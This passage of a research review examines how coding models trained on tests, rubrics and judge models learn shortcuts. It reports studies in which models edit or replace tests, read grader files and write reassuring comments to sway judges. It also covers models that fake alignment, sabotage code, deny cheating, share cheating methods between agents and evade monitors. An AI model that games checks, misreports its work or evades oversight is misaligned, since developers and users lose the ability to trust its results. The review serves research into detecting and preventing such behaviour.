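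Kadam is the sole author of both the review and the experiment. Claude Opus 5.5 screened the studies and extracted their results, and Kadam reviewed its decisions. The model was also the judge in the table. Kadam checked its ratings against those of a second judge model and human raters, but the human raters were Kadam and colleagues from the same company. Another group should repeat the experiment, particularly the comparison on independent measures.

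### Asking for better code

Kadam tried a simpler alternative to training, which was to add an instruction to the prompt naming the desired code qualities. With one attempt per task, this increased maintainability warnings on all four models tested, by 4.0 to 7.1 per 1,000 lines. The programs were also 9–14% longer, so warnings per program rose too. Asking for a plan before the code also increased warnings. Neither prompt changed complexity or the judge's rating much.

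When Kadam drew four or more attempts and chose the best, the apparent benefit of the prompts came from ranking the attempts by warnings, since best-of-n without the extra instruction did as well or better. The tasks used to count these warnings already included a requirement such as readable names or short functions, so the experiment tested a general reminder on top of a specific request. An instruction could do more on tasks with no stated quality requirement.

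In other studies, the effect seems to depend on the wording and the model. In one that Kadam reviewed, telling the model to act as someone who follows best practices for maintainability reduced linter warnings and complexity but also slightly reduced correctness. The SlopCodeBench prompt that listed particular habits to avoid also produced tidier code. When Yao and colleagues asked their original models for maintainable code on APPS+, the share of programs that passed Mypy rose from 16% to 23% with the largest model but fell from 22% to 19% with the smallest. After training with REAL, the share was above 90% for both.

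## Language models as judges of code quality

In Kadam's experiment, training cut maintainability warnings by a third, but a judge model's ratings of the code barely changed. A judge model is a language model that scores another model's output, usually against a written list of criteria called a rubric. It can assess things that an analyzer cannot, such as whether a variable name is misleading, but training on its scores also reinforces whatever it rewards by mistake.

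### From a patch to a score

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, describe a typical design from the company Scale AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first explores the repository and writes a rubric of about 20 items. The items ask whether the edits are small and in the right place, whether the patch does what the task description requires, whether it avoids tricks such as weakening tests, and whether it should run correctly. Each item has a weight of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (must have). A second model, GPT-5, then answers yes or no to each item:

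score = weight of the satisfied items ÷ weight of all items

GPT-5 receives the task description, the rubric and the finished patch, and it runs no code. It doesn't get the record of how the agent worked, because earlier research found that an agent's reasoning can sway a judge.

Exploring the repository makes the rubric items more specific. For one task, a rubric based only on the description required changes to the code that handles certain operators, while the rubric based on the repository named the class and method to add. When the researchers used rubrics to choose the best of 16 attempts, the attempts chosen with rubrics written without the repository solved 4.0 percentage points fewer problems for one coding model and 1.4 fewer for another. But an item that names a method can reject a good patch that solves the problem differently, just as a test that requires `get_rate` can.

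Other projects set the weights differently. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) gives each criterion its own weight and includes criteria about the agent's conduct, such as whether it keeps repeating a useless check. *CODESKILL* (2026), which trains a model to write reusable advice for coding agents, uses the share of yes/no questions that the judge answers with yes as the score. A topic's weight therefore depends on how many questions cover it. A rubric with six questions about naming and one about leaked keys would give naming six times as much weight as leaked keys.

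### A rubric for the exchange-rate task

A short rubric for the shop's exchange-rate function could cover the made-up fallback, the pasted key and the silenced type checker.

| Criterion | Weight | Looser wording | What the looser wording lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the service fails, the function never returns a rate that the service did not report | 3 | "Handles errors from the service" | A handler that returns 1.0 |
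| No key or password appears in the patch, including in default values and settings files | 3 | "Reads the key from an environment variable" | A variable with the real key as its default |
| The patch does not silence a checker unless the warning is a false alarm | 2 | "Passes the type checker" | A `# type: ignore` comment |
| Requests go through the shop's existing module | 1 | | |
| Names are clear | 1 | | |

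With the looser wording, training could favour the fallback. A patch with all three defects could score 1, while one that lets the error reach the calling code could score only 0.7 because it contains no error handling.

The strict wording has a problem too. A patch whose only fault is the fallback scores 7 out of 10, which meets the 0.7 threshold Raghavendra and colleagues use for accepting a patch. GRPO would give a clean attempt in the same group a higher advantage, but the patch with the fallback still gets a positive advantage if the other attempts average less than 0.7.

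*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that avoids this by giving a score of zero to any patch that fails a criterion marked as a blocker. The remaining criteria contribute to a weighted score. The benchmark comes from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, and maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and marked the blockers. Language models judge only soft qualities such as readability, while programs check whatever they can.

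One task is to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints every warning in a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning but wrote the other lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but a blocker rejects the patch because the message will be split in two if somebody later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` prints.

The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. They tried to pass their own rubric with a deliberately bad solution, then checked that the rubric accepted a valid but unusual one. They also wrote four solutions of different quality to see whether the scores distinguished them.

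### A hidden error that passed every test

Raghavendra and colleagues give an example of a swallowed error that tests missed. Users of the plotting library Matplotlib reported a crash when saving a figure with a smaller chart inside it. The code that positions the small chart needed an object called a renderer and sometimes received `None`. A patch by the model Qwen3-32B returned a box of zero size whenever the renderer was missing or an error occurred. This stopped the crash and passed all the benchmark's tests, but the layout now ignored the small chart. The patch lost marks under the rubric, which required the chart to keep its size and position.

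The same rubric also required one particular fix, which sets a certain attribute before the failing call. Such requirements are common. In a sample of 100 problems, the researchers looked at patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7. They used GPT-5 to classify the rubric's objections to these patches, so one judge model was assessing the work of another. It classed 54% of the objections as useful, most often because the patch missed the cause of the bug or an unusual case. The other 46% were redundant, too specific or in conflict with the task.

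The rubrics worked fairly well as a substitute for tests. When Qwen3-Coder made 16 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified, picking an attempt at random solved 39.6% of the problems, picking by rubric solved 54.2%, and picking a correct attempt whenever there was one would have solved 65.6%. The researchers did not use the rubrics as a training score.

### What AI companies report about training with rubrics

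In *Introducing SWE-1.5*, Teo, Jha and colleagues (2025) describe how Cognition trained a coding model with tests, rubrics for code quality, and an agent that tries out the finished product in a browser. They write that training only on tests produces verbose code with too many try-catch blocks. This claim from a developer directly supports the suspicion that such training teaches models to hide errors, but they give no counts. They also describe the training as small in scale and report no measure of the model's code quality.

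Cosine's *Training Against Slop* (2026) describes training a model with a check that its code works and penalties for needless complexity, duplicated logic, dead code and departures from a project's conventions. The model's score on a test called Slop-Bench rose by 5.6 percentage points, from about 20% to about 26%. Cosine doesn't say which of the penalties a judge model calculates. It also doesn't report results for a copy trained on correctness alone, so other parts of the training may explain the gain.

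*PrismaCoder* (2026) uses rubric scores directly as the GRPO reward for programs that produce visual output. A program that fails to run scores zero, and a judge model scores the others on both their code and their output.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, use a judge to select training examples at ByteDance. While an agent works on a task, it proposes several next steps, and the judge picks one using four equally weighted criteria: following a sensible workflow, gaining information, planning and avoiding errors. The judge also receives the human-written patch. The attempt becomes a training example only if its final patch passes the tests. A model trained on these examples solved more test problems than one trained on attempts selected by tests alone. But the criteria concern the agent's conduct, so an agent that works efficiently can still leave a key in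 the code.

### A reward model that predicts test results

A prompted judge is a general-purpose model given instructions, and its developer can change the criteria by editing those instructions. A trained reward model has learned to produce a numerical score from many labelled examples, so its criteria depend on the labels.

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that, once trained, scores software agents' work without tests. They collected attempts by Qwen and Claude models and labelled each by whether its patch passed the fail-to-pass tests. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to read a whole attempt and answer YES or NO. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of both answers.

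Given one successful and one failed attempt, the reward model scored the successful one higher 75–78% of the time. Using it to pick the best of 32 attempts raised Qwen3-Coder-Max's score on SWE-bench Verified from 67.0% to 74.6%. But its labels came from tests, which don't penalise a key pasted into the code, so the model wasn't trained to penalise one either.

Shum and colleagues then used the reward model in reinforcement learning. A patch that solved the problem earned 1 point plus the reward model's score, a failed patch earned only the reward model's score, and an unfinished attempt lost half a point. The model trained on this combined reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% after training on tests alone. Training on the reward model alone improved results faster at first, but they levelled off below those from the combined reward. On four other benchmarks, the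 combined reward did about as well as tests alone.

Combining test results with a reward model's scores lets training learn from groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails. In those groups, the reward model's scores alone determine the advantages. Suppose eight attempts all pass, and the reward model gives four of them 0.92 and four 0.90. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the advantages are +1 and −1, as large as if four attempts had failed. If the reward model slightly prefers longer code, training could then favor length as strongly as it would favor passing the tests.

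A weak reward model can ruin training. Shum and colleagues compared two early versions of a reward model that were almost equally good at picking the best of n attempts. Using the first to pick improved results by 4.7 points, and using the second improved them by 4.5. But the second was worse at separating success from failure in general, and its scores differed from the true success rates by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with 8 for the first. Training went smoothly with the first version and collapsed with the second. Best-of-n results alone therefore don't show whether a judge is safe to train on.

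### Reward models beyond correctness

*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) tested about 50 reward models on about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight programming languages. One program in each pair is better in a particular respect, such as security. Many pairs show code from GitHub before and after a programmer improved it. The table gives the share of pairs in which each model scored the better program higher, where guessing would get 50%.

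| Reward model | Correctness | Readability and maintainability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-32B | 74% | 46% | 50% |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM | 79% | 57% | 64% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 88% | 75% | 78% |
| Themis-RM-8B, trained on correctness only | 90% | 62% | 76% |
| Themis-RM-8B | 92% | 86% | 93% |
| Themis-RM-32B | 94% | 88% | 95% |

AceCodeRM, which specialises in code, was no better than guessing on readability and security. Athene, a general-purpose model, did much better, so the paper is too harsh on the best existing models when it describes them as largely unusable beyond correctness. In the clearest comparison, between the two 8-billion-parameter Themis models, the one trained only on correctness had nearly the same accuracy on correctness as the other but scored 24 points lower on readability.

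Models that write out their verdicts generally did worse than those that produce only a number, especially if they also had to create their own rubric. A written rating is often too coarse to distinguish two similar programs.

Themis had an advantage on this benchmark because its training pairs came from GitHub through the same procedure, though from other repositories and earlier years. Telling a programmer's fix from the original is also easier in some ways than ranking one model's eight attempts, which may all share a flaw. Paul and colleagues did not use Themis to train a model that writes code.

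### What sways a judge

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) lists known biases of judge models, which tend to favour the first answer they read, longer answers, and their own answers. Scoring each attempt separately removes the effect of order and limits the preference for length. A lab that uses one of its own models as the judge may still reward code that resembles the judge's own.

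*Bias in the Loop* (2026) added misleading cues to the prompts of judges that compared pieces of code. Some cues concerned an answer's length or tone, and others suggested that it came from an authority or had already been refined. Accuracy rose sharply when the cue pointed to the right answer and collapsed when it pointed to the wrong one, especially on hard problems. Two judges, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, had almost the same biases. Larger judges may be less affected by such cues.

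A model can put such claims in the code itself:

```python
    return 1.0  # fallback agreed with finance
```

A model may write in a code comment that others agreed to its approach, and a judge that reads only the patch cannot check whether they did. If such a comment raises the score in some attempts, training makes these comments more common. The grader could delete comments before judging, but then the judge could not assess whether they are accurate or helpful.

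### How well judges detect reward hacking

In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested whether models detect reward hacking in long coding sessions. Their benchmark, TRACE, has 517 sessions with an average of 26 messages each. In 268 of them, the agent games its task in one or more of 54 ways, from editing tests to adding type hints for show. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions, and three software engineers checked them.

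GPT-5.2, the best judge, had a macro F1 score of 45% when it read one session at a time. Macro F1 penalizes both missed hacks and false alarms. On the full collection, labeling every session clean would score about 33%, and guessing at random would score about 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 never raised a false alarm but missed most of the hacks.

Reading ten sessions together raised GPT-5.2's score to 63%. This suits GRPO, which already produces attempts in groups. But the judges did better when most sessions in a group were clean, so as a hack spread during training, catching it would become more important but also harder.

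The judges recognised edited tests fairly well and manipulated style badly. Deshpande and colleagues read a sample of the judges' reasoning and found three common mistakes:

- The judge trusted the user. If the user in the session accepted the work, the judge often called it clean.
- The judge trusted the agent. If the agent openly admitted that its code was inefficient, the judge took this as a sign of good faith.
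- The judge treated very poor code, such as hardcoded values, as ordinary bad engineering.

For a score function, the last mistake matters least, because the code deserves a low score whether or not the judge calls it a hack. The first two matter more because an agent can learn to write reassuring messages. Raghavendra and colleagues withhold the session from the judge, which prevents this but also hides tricks that don't appear in the patch.

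The sessions are synthetic and were generated with prompts for subtle hacks, so the results may not match those in real training. Models have also improved since January 2026.

### Disagreement and cost

The three best judges in TRACE agreed with one another on 90.9% of verdicts. Repeated runs of the same judge agreed 90.1% of the time, but only 70.0% for style manipulation. Because the judges agree so often and miss many of the same hacks, a majority vote would correct few mistakes.

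Narrow yes/no questions make a judge more consistent, though it can still give the same wrong answer every time. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 answer 100 items from Claude Sonnet 4.5's rubrics five times each, and its answer changed on 2% of them. With rubrics written by the weaker Qwen3-32B, the answer changed on 9% of items. For comparison, the maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged.

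Grading a patch with a language model is cheap. An automatic rubric cost about 25 cents to write and 0.3 cents per patch to apply. At those prices, grading 32 attempts at each *CodeMidas* task would cost about $1,900, while human reviewers would need almost 30,000 hours. Grading whole sessions costs more because they are long. Only 12.5% of the attempts Shum and colleagues scored fit into 32,000 tokens. If a carefully tested rubric takes a maintainer 40 hours, it is the largest expense.

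### Learning to please the judge, and a critic that adapts

A fixed judge becomes less useful as the model in training learns what the judge rewards. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *RLAC* with a critic, a language model that reads a program and proposes a test the program is likely to fail. When they kept the critic fixed, the share of its tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds of training. Its tests had become small variations on earlier ones, and the coding model avoided them by writing simpler or shorter programs instead of fixing its bugs.

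Their method therefore trains the critic as well. It relies on a simple fact. If each possible check gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, then

the program passes every check exactly when the lowest result is 1.

So a grader that can find the check most likely to fail does not need to run the others. Each round has four steps:

1. The coding model writes several programs for a task.
2. The critic reads each program and proposes a test that it expects to fail.
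3. An outside validator, which is not part of either model, determines whether the program really fails a valid test.
4. If it does, training rewards the critic. If not, it rewards the coding model.

The validator discourages the critic from inventing faults, because invented faults receive no reward. When the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones in a separate biography-writing task, the model ended up slightly less accurate than before training.

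A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 93.3% of the HumanEval problems with the adaptive critic and 92.1% with the fixed critic, up from 91.5%. Across nine benchmark scores, training with the adaptive critic averaged 56.6%, compared with 55.9% for ordinary training on tests and 55.3% for training with AceCodeRM. The gain over ordinary training on tests was less than a point, but the method ran 192,000 tests instead of 7.86 million.

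The critic appeals to the shop mainly because, unlike whoever writes the hidden tests, it sees the attempt first. It could notice an invented default deep inside one attempt and propose a test for it. It could also point to a line that contains a key, which a simple text search can confirm. But somebody must still decide what should happen when the rate service fails; otherwise the validator has no right answer to compare with. Such a validator also can't settle whether a name is misleading.

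### Better judges, combined with tests

The best reply to these objections is that judges improve as models do and can be combined with other methods, and there is some evidence for both points. Paul and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect programs altered in ways that fool judges. The smallest Themis model chose the correct program 50–53% of the time, and the largest 81–83%. In Raghavendra and colleagues' study, rubrics written by the strongest models led to the right choice on about 54% of problems, compared with about 43% for rubrics written by Qwen3-32B. The model that applied the rubric mattered less, as GPT-5-mini scored only 2.4 points below GPT-5 at its highest setting.

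However, the model being trained also improves, and has many chances to find cases the judge still gets wrong. Combining the judge's score with test results limits the damage. In Shum and colleagues' formula, a patch that fails the tests can never outscore one that passes, however high the reward model rates it. Their three-point gain over tests alone is the strongest evidence for combining tests with a reward model in training. Raghavendra and colleagues found that rubrics and generated tests together selected better patches than either did alone.

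FrontierCode uses a language model to adapt the tests to each attempt. If a correct function is named `exchange_rate` and the tests call `get_rate`, the model changes the name in the tests and runs them. This fixes tests that are too strict without relying on the model to judge whether the code works.

Most of these gains are in passing tests, which barely measures whether code hides errors, contains keys or silences checkers. Researchers could find out whether a rubric improves these other aspects of the code by training two copies of a model, one on tests alone and one on tests with a rubric, and having maintainers review the patches without knowing which copy wrote them. None of the projects described here has reported such a comparison.

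## When training picks up shortcuts, and how far they spread

Most of the defects described so far are careless code. A function that returns a made-up exchange rate, or has a key pasted into it, is still a real attempt at what the shop's owner asked for. A model can also pass by cheating, for instance by changing the tests or finding the expected answers somewhere it was not meant to look. A pass/fail score gives both a 1, so training strengthens both. But careless code does at least part of the job, while a pass obtained by cheating is no evidence that the model did any of it.

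### Telling careless code from cheating

It helps to ask whether the code would serve any purpose if nobody were scoring it. The fallback rate of 1.0 would still keep the invoice code from crashing, but a changed test would be useless. This doesn't settle every case, because a model might add the same fallback to pass a test it predicts will check only for a positive number. The code would be identical, so only the model's reasoning could show why it added the fallback.

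Confusing cheating with honest bugs distorts measurements. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* introduced about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of flawed grader and one secure grader. It measured cheating by how much higher the flawed graders scored an attempt than the secure one did. However, many of the differences came from honest attempts that had bugs a flawed grader didn't test for.

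*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) avoids this by recording two results for each run. One program recomputes the correct answer outside the sandbox. Another searches the log of the agent's actions for signs of cheating, such as reading the grader's own files or skipping required steps and inventing their results. A run can therefore be correct and still count as cheating. OpenAI's o3 solved 87.9% of the tasks, the second-highest rate among the 13 models, and cheated in 11.8% of its runs.

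### Cheating after reinforcement learning

Thaman's tasks include cleaning data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing lost records. All of them have honest solutions. Thaman planted no loopholes, but used a set-up similar to common public benchmarks, where the agent can access some of the grader's files.

The comparison most relevant to training is between two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and a first stage of training on text. DeepSeek-V3, which was then trained mainly on worked examples, cheated in 0.6% of runs (margin of error 0.1–2.6%), while R1-Zero, which went straight to reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9% (10.0–18.5%). The ranges do not overlap, and R1-Zero cheated more in all four families of tasks.

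This is strong evidence that the two ways of training lead to different behaviour, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero was also trained without the worked examples, which might have taught it to do tasks properly. Thaman therefore calls the comparison observational.

The table shows some of the other results. The hard versions of the tasks have the same loopholes but take more work to solve honestly, with a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12.

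| Model | Cheating on standard tasks | Cheating on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |

At each of the four companies, the model that Thaman classes as more dominated by reinforcement learning cheated more. However, Thaman could not verify how the companies other than DeepSeek had trained their models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a company can evidently reduce the rate of cheating in a later model.

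All 13 models cheated more on the hard versions. When Thaman chained tasks together, cheating also rose sharply at the fifth step, the first whose result the agent could not check itself. Among models that show their reasoning, the agent explicitly justified the shortcut in 72% of the cheating runs, typically by saying that it was more efficient or that time was short.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found a similar link with difficulty. Models worked on unseen problems in an environment that could not leak the answer. Nearly every model still searched for it, in increasingly specialised places and mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak the answer. The searches are consistent with that explanation, but a stuck agent may also inspect everything it can open. Gui tested only finished models, so the results don't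 show which explanation is right.

Højmark and colleagues compared stages of a single training run, so differences between companies did not affect the comparison. They suspect that a model repeatedly scored by a grader learns to follow the grader, because that earns reward under almost any scoring rule. Such a model is hard to recognise because, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, it acts exactly like a model that pursues the intended goal. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right because the coin it was rewarded for collecting always lay at the right-hand end of the level.

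This is why the researchers gave copies of o3 conflicting beliefs about what graders and users prefer. The run they examined was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so safety training cannot explain why the model increasingly sided with the grader. The project also linked this tendency to cheating. Apollo Research reports that the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference was 33% for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 86% for a copy trained to cheat.

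### A bad score or the course of training

The usual explanation for these shortcuts is a badly specified score, and the usual remedy is a better grader. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Prime Intellect, which sells tools for reinforcement learning, argues that whether a model learns to exploit a flaw in the score also depends on how training unfolds.

Its experiments used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and mostly involved short texts that had to follow rules, such as using no commas. The visible score measured how well a text followed the rules. A hidden bonus rewarded one arbitrary word, such as "silver", that the prompt never asked for. With *w* as the weight of the bonus,

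score = (1 − *w*) × visible score + *w* × hidden bonus.

In one experiment, a model wrote stories about an ancient forest and was rewarded for using a particular word, which varied in how common it was before training. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.8% of stories at the start and in half of them after 11 training steps. "Midnight" started at 1.6% and took 18 steps to reach half, while "copper" started at 0.3% and took 45. "Tuesday" started at only 0.16%, but after 100 steps it appeared in 47.7% of stories and was still rising. A rare shortcut therefore spreads slowly but can still become common. Part of the delay comes from waiting for the word to appear at all. If a batch contains 128 stories, about four out of five batches would have no "Tuesday" in them at the start.

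In the next experiment, the hidden bonus stayed the same while the visible task became easier or harder.

| What earned the visible score | Visible score during training | Steps until half the texts contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Following every rule | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Following the easiest rule | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Following any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all the rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
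| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The hidden word spread fastest when the visible score could not improve, either because the task was too hard or because the model already did it perfectly. The bonus was then the main remaining difference between attempts. When Prime Intellect banned the letter *v*, which should have ruled out the hidden word "silver", the visible task became harder and the word spread more readily.

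These experiments used small models and planted words, and Prime Intellect gives only one figure per condition, so a difference such as 51 versus 58 steps may be chance. The results also depend on a bad score, because "silver" would have earned nothing without the bonus. The score determines which shortcuts can earn reward, while how soon a model finds them and whether honest work competes with them depend on the course of training.

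The same reasoning applies to tests, except that when a pass/fail score is the only reward and every attempt passes, training has no attempt to favour over the others. The danger comes from hard tasks. Suppose a task's sandbox has a loophole and one of 32 attempts uses it. If half of all the attempts pass, including that one, GRPO gives the cheating attempt an advantage of +1, the same as each honest success. If the task is so hard that the other 31 fail, the cheating attempt gets +5.6 and the others get −0.18 each, so cheating is the only behaviour that training can strengthen.

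This suggests that weak tests don't lead to cheating mainly by rewarding careless code. A model gains little by cheating when loose tests already accept sloppy work. Tests that are too strict are more dangerous. If they require a name that the task never states, such as `get_rate`, an agent that finds the name by looking where it shouldn't gets nearly all the reward.

When EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on its flawed graders, they learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for flaws. The group then fine-tuned larger models on examples of 13 kinds of cheating and tested them on 13 new kinds. When told to look for flaws, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both exploited about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%. The two models were about equally able to cheat, but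 GPT-OSS was more likely to do so without being told to look for flaws, so results from one family of models may not hold for another.

### From one kind of cheating to others

In an early experiment, Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious opportunities to cheat. The first task rewarded the model for flattering the user's political views, and a later one rewarded it for altering a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. In the last task, the model could change a copy of its own code to increase its reward. Cheating learned at each stage carried over to later stages that the model had not yet trained on.

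In a larger study, published in November 2025 and discussed by Thaman, researchers at Anthropic told a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either through invented documents or in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on a selection of real coding environments that the company had used to train its own models. As expected, the model learned to cheat.

The model also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals of its own. When the researchers used it as a coding agent, it attempted sabotage, including in the study's own code. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave acceptably in chats, but the problems persisted when it worked as an agent.

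Stopping the model from cheating during training reduced the effect, as did more varied safety training. A third measure that reduced it, called inoculation prompting, changes the training prompts to present the cheating as acceptable. The model may still cheat, but it no longer learns to do so against instructions, which seems to limit how far the behaviour spreads.

The researchers told the model how to cheat and chose the environments, so the study shows what can happen but not how often it happens in ordinary training. It also looked at deliberate cheating rather than poor style, so it is not evidence that a model which learns to hide errors or paste keys into code will go on to deceive its users.

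Betley and colleagues (2025), cited by Thaman, fine-tuned a model on examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. The model then behaved badly in response to unrelated prompts. Training on bad code can therefore affect more than coding, at least when the code is consistently harmful and the harm is concealed. Training on test results is different because successful attempts include clean code as well as careless code, and few of the flaws look like attempts to harm anyone. Whether rewarding code with hidden errors or hardcoded keys can have a similar but weaker effect remains untested.

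### Spread without training

Cheating can also spread between agents whose weights never change. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents that could see a record of their teammates' work. The instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted.

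Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned it down. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on new problems with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen an empty record.

High rates of cheating among teams of agents are thus weak evidence about training, since an example in the shared record may be enough to cause them. Outside designed experiments, agents also exchange ideas about how to cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated during a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive its automatic scorer.

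### Penalties, screening and changed prompts

The most direct comparison of remedies during training used Qwen 3 4B, a small model, on medium and hard programming puzzles. The researchers left a loophole in the sandbox that let the model replace the tests with its own. Before training, the model exploited the loophole, or tried to, in 0.09% of attempts. It learned to exploit the loophole after 80 to 100 steps of GRPO, and by step 200 it was cheating on about 79% of new problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly and replaced the tests anyway. A copy trained without the loophole almost never cheated.

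The researchers then tried two remedies that use a monitor to detect cheating. A penalty lowers the score of a flagged attempt, while screening removes the attempt from training. With a perfect monitor, the penalty kept cheating near zero and screening kept it to 0.9%. Screening was slightly worse because it left in attempts that both solved the problem and replaced the tests. Those attempts earned full reward, so the habit of replacing tests continued to grow.

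Imperfect monitors gave less predictable results:

- With a monitor made to be right 90% of the time, the penalty left an average cheating rate of 15%, because one run learned to cheat.
- A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, was right only 80% of the time, but with the penalty it prevented cheating in every run.
- A judge model was right about half the time during training. It still caught 85–95% of the cheating, and with the penalty it gave some protection. With screening, two of three runs learned to cheat.

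The judge's false alarms also penalised or removed honest attempts, so the model learned less about programming. In runs where cheating took hold, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points, possibly because the model had learned to evade it. There were only three runs per condition, too few to be sure.

Inoculation prompting worked unevenly here. By the end of training, the model rarely cheated in some runs and cheated almost all the time in others. The prompt that protected best against cheating also harmed the model's programming the most. These results are compatible with the Anthropic result, which was about whether cheating leads to other misbehaviour, not how much the model cheats.

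Forbidding a shortcut may be worse than permitting it. Prime Intellect told its 1-billion-parameter model not to write about metals or metallic colours, and the model's use of "silver" began to rise sharply at step 41 instead of step 64. When the model had permission to optimise for any scoring pattern, the rise began at step 51. A 3-billion-parameter model also picked up the word sooner under the ban, at step 53 instead of step 66, but with permission it did not pick up the word within 100 steps. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals made related words more likely, even though the instruction forbade them. Larger models may handle negation better.

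Closing the loopholes avoids the need for a monitor. Thaman restricted which files the agents could read, protected the grader's files and checked each step explicitly. Cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, while the share of tasks solved hardly changed (83.2% against 82.8%). Thaman tested finished models, but a builder can secure a training sandbox in the same ways, so that the blocked shortcuts no longer earn rewards.

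Screening out careless code would have the same weakness as screening in the experiment. If a lab removed attempts that simply hardcoded a key, attempts that read the environment variable but kept the hardcoded key as a default could remain in training, and the habit could spread.

### The newest models

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. The testing company Gray Swan published more favourable results on 1 December. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal lists many of the results.

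| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic, so the improvement does not extend to all developers. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5, although the margin of error for the newer model runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The scores do not show what OpenAI and Anthropic changed. The companies may have repaired their graders, penalised cheating or added safety training. The low rates also may not hold on harder tasks, since Thaman found that models that never cheated on standard tasks did so on harder ones.

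Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. This definition is broader than gaming a test suite, but it does not cover code quality, so a model could score 0% for cheating and still write an API key into every program.
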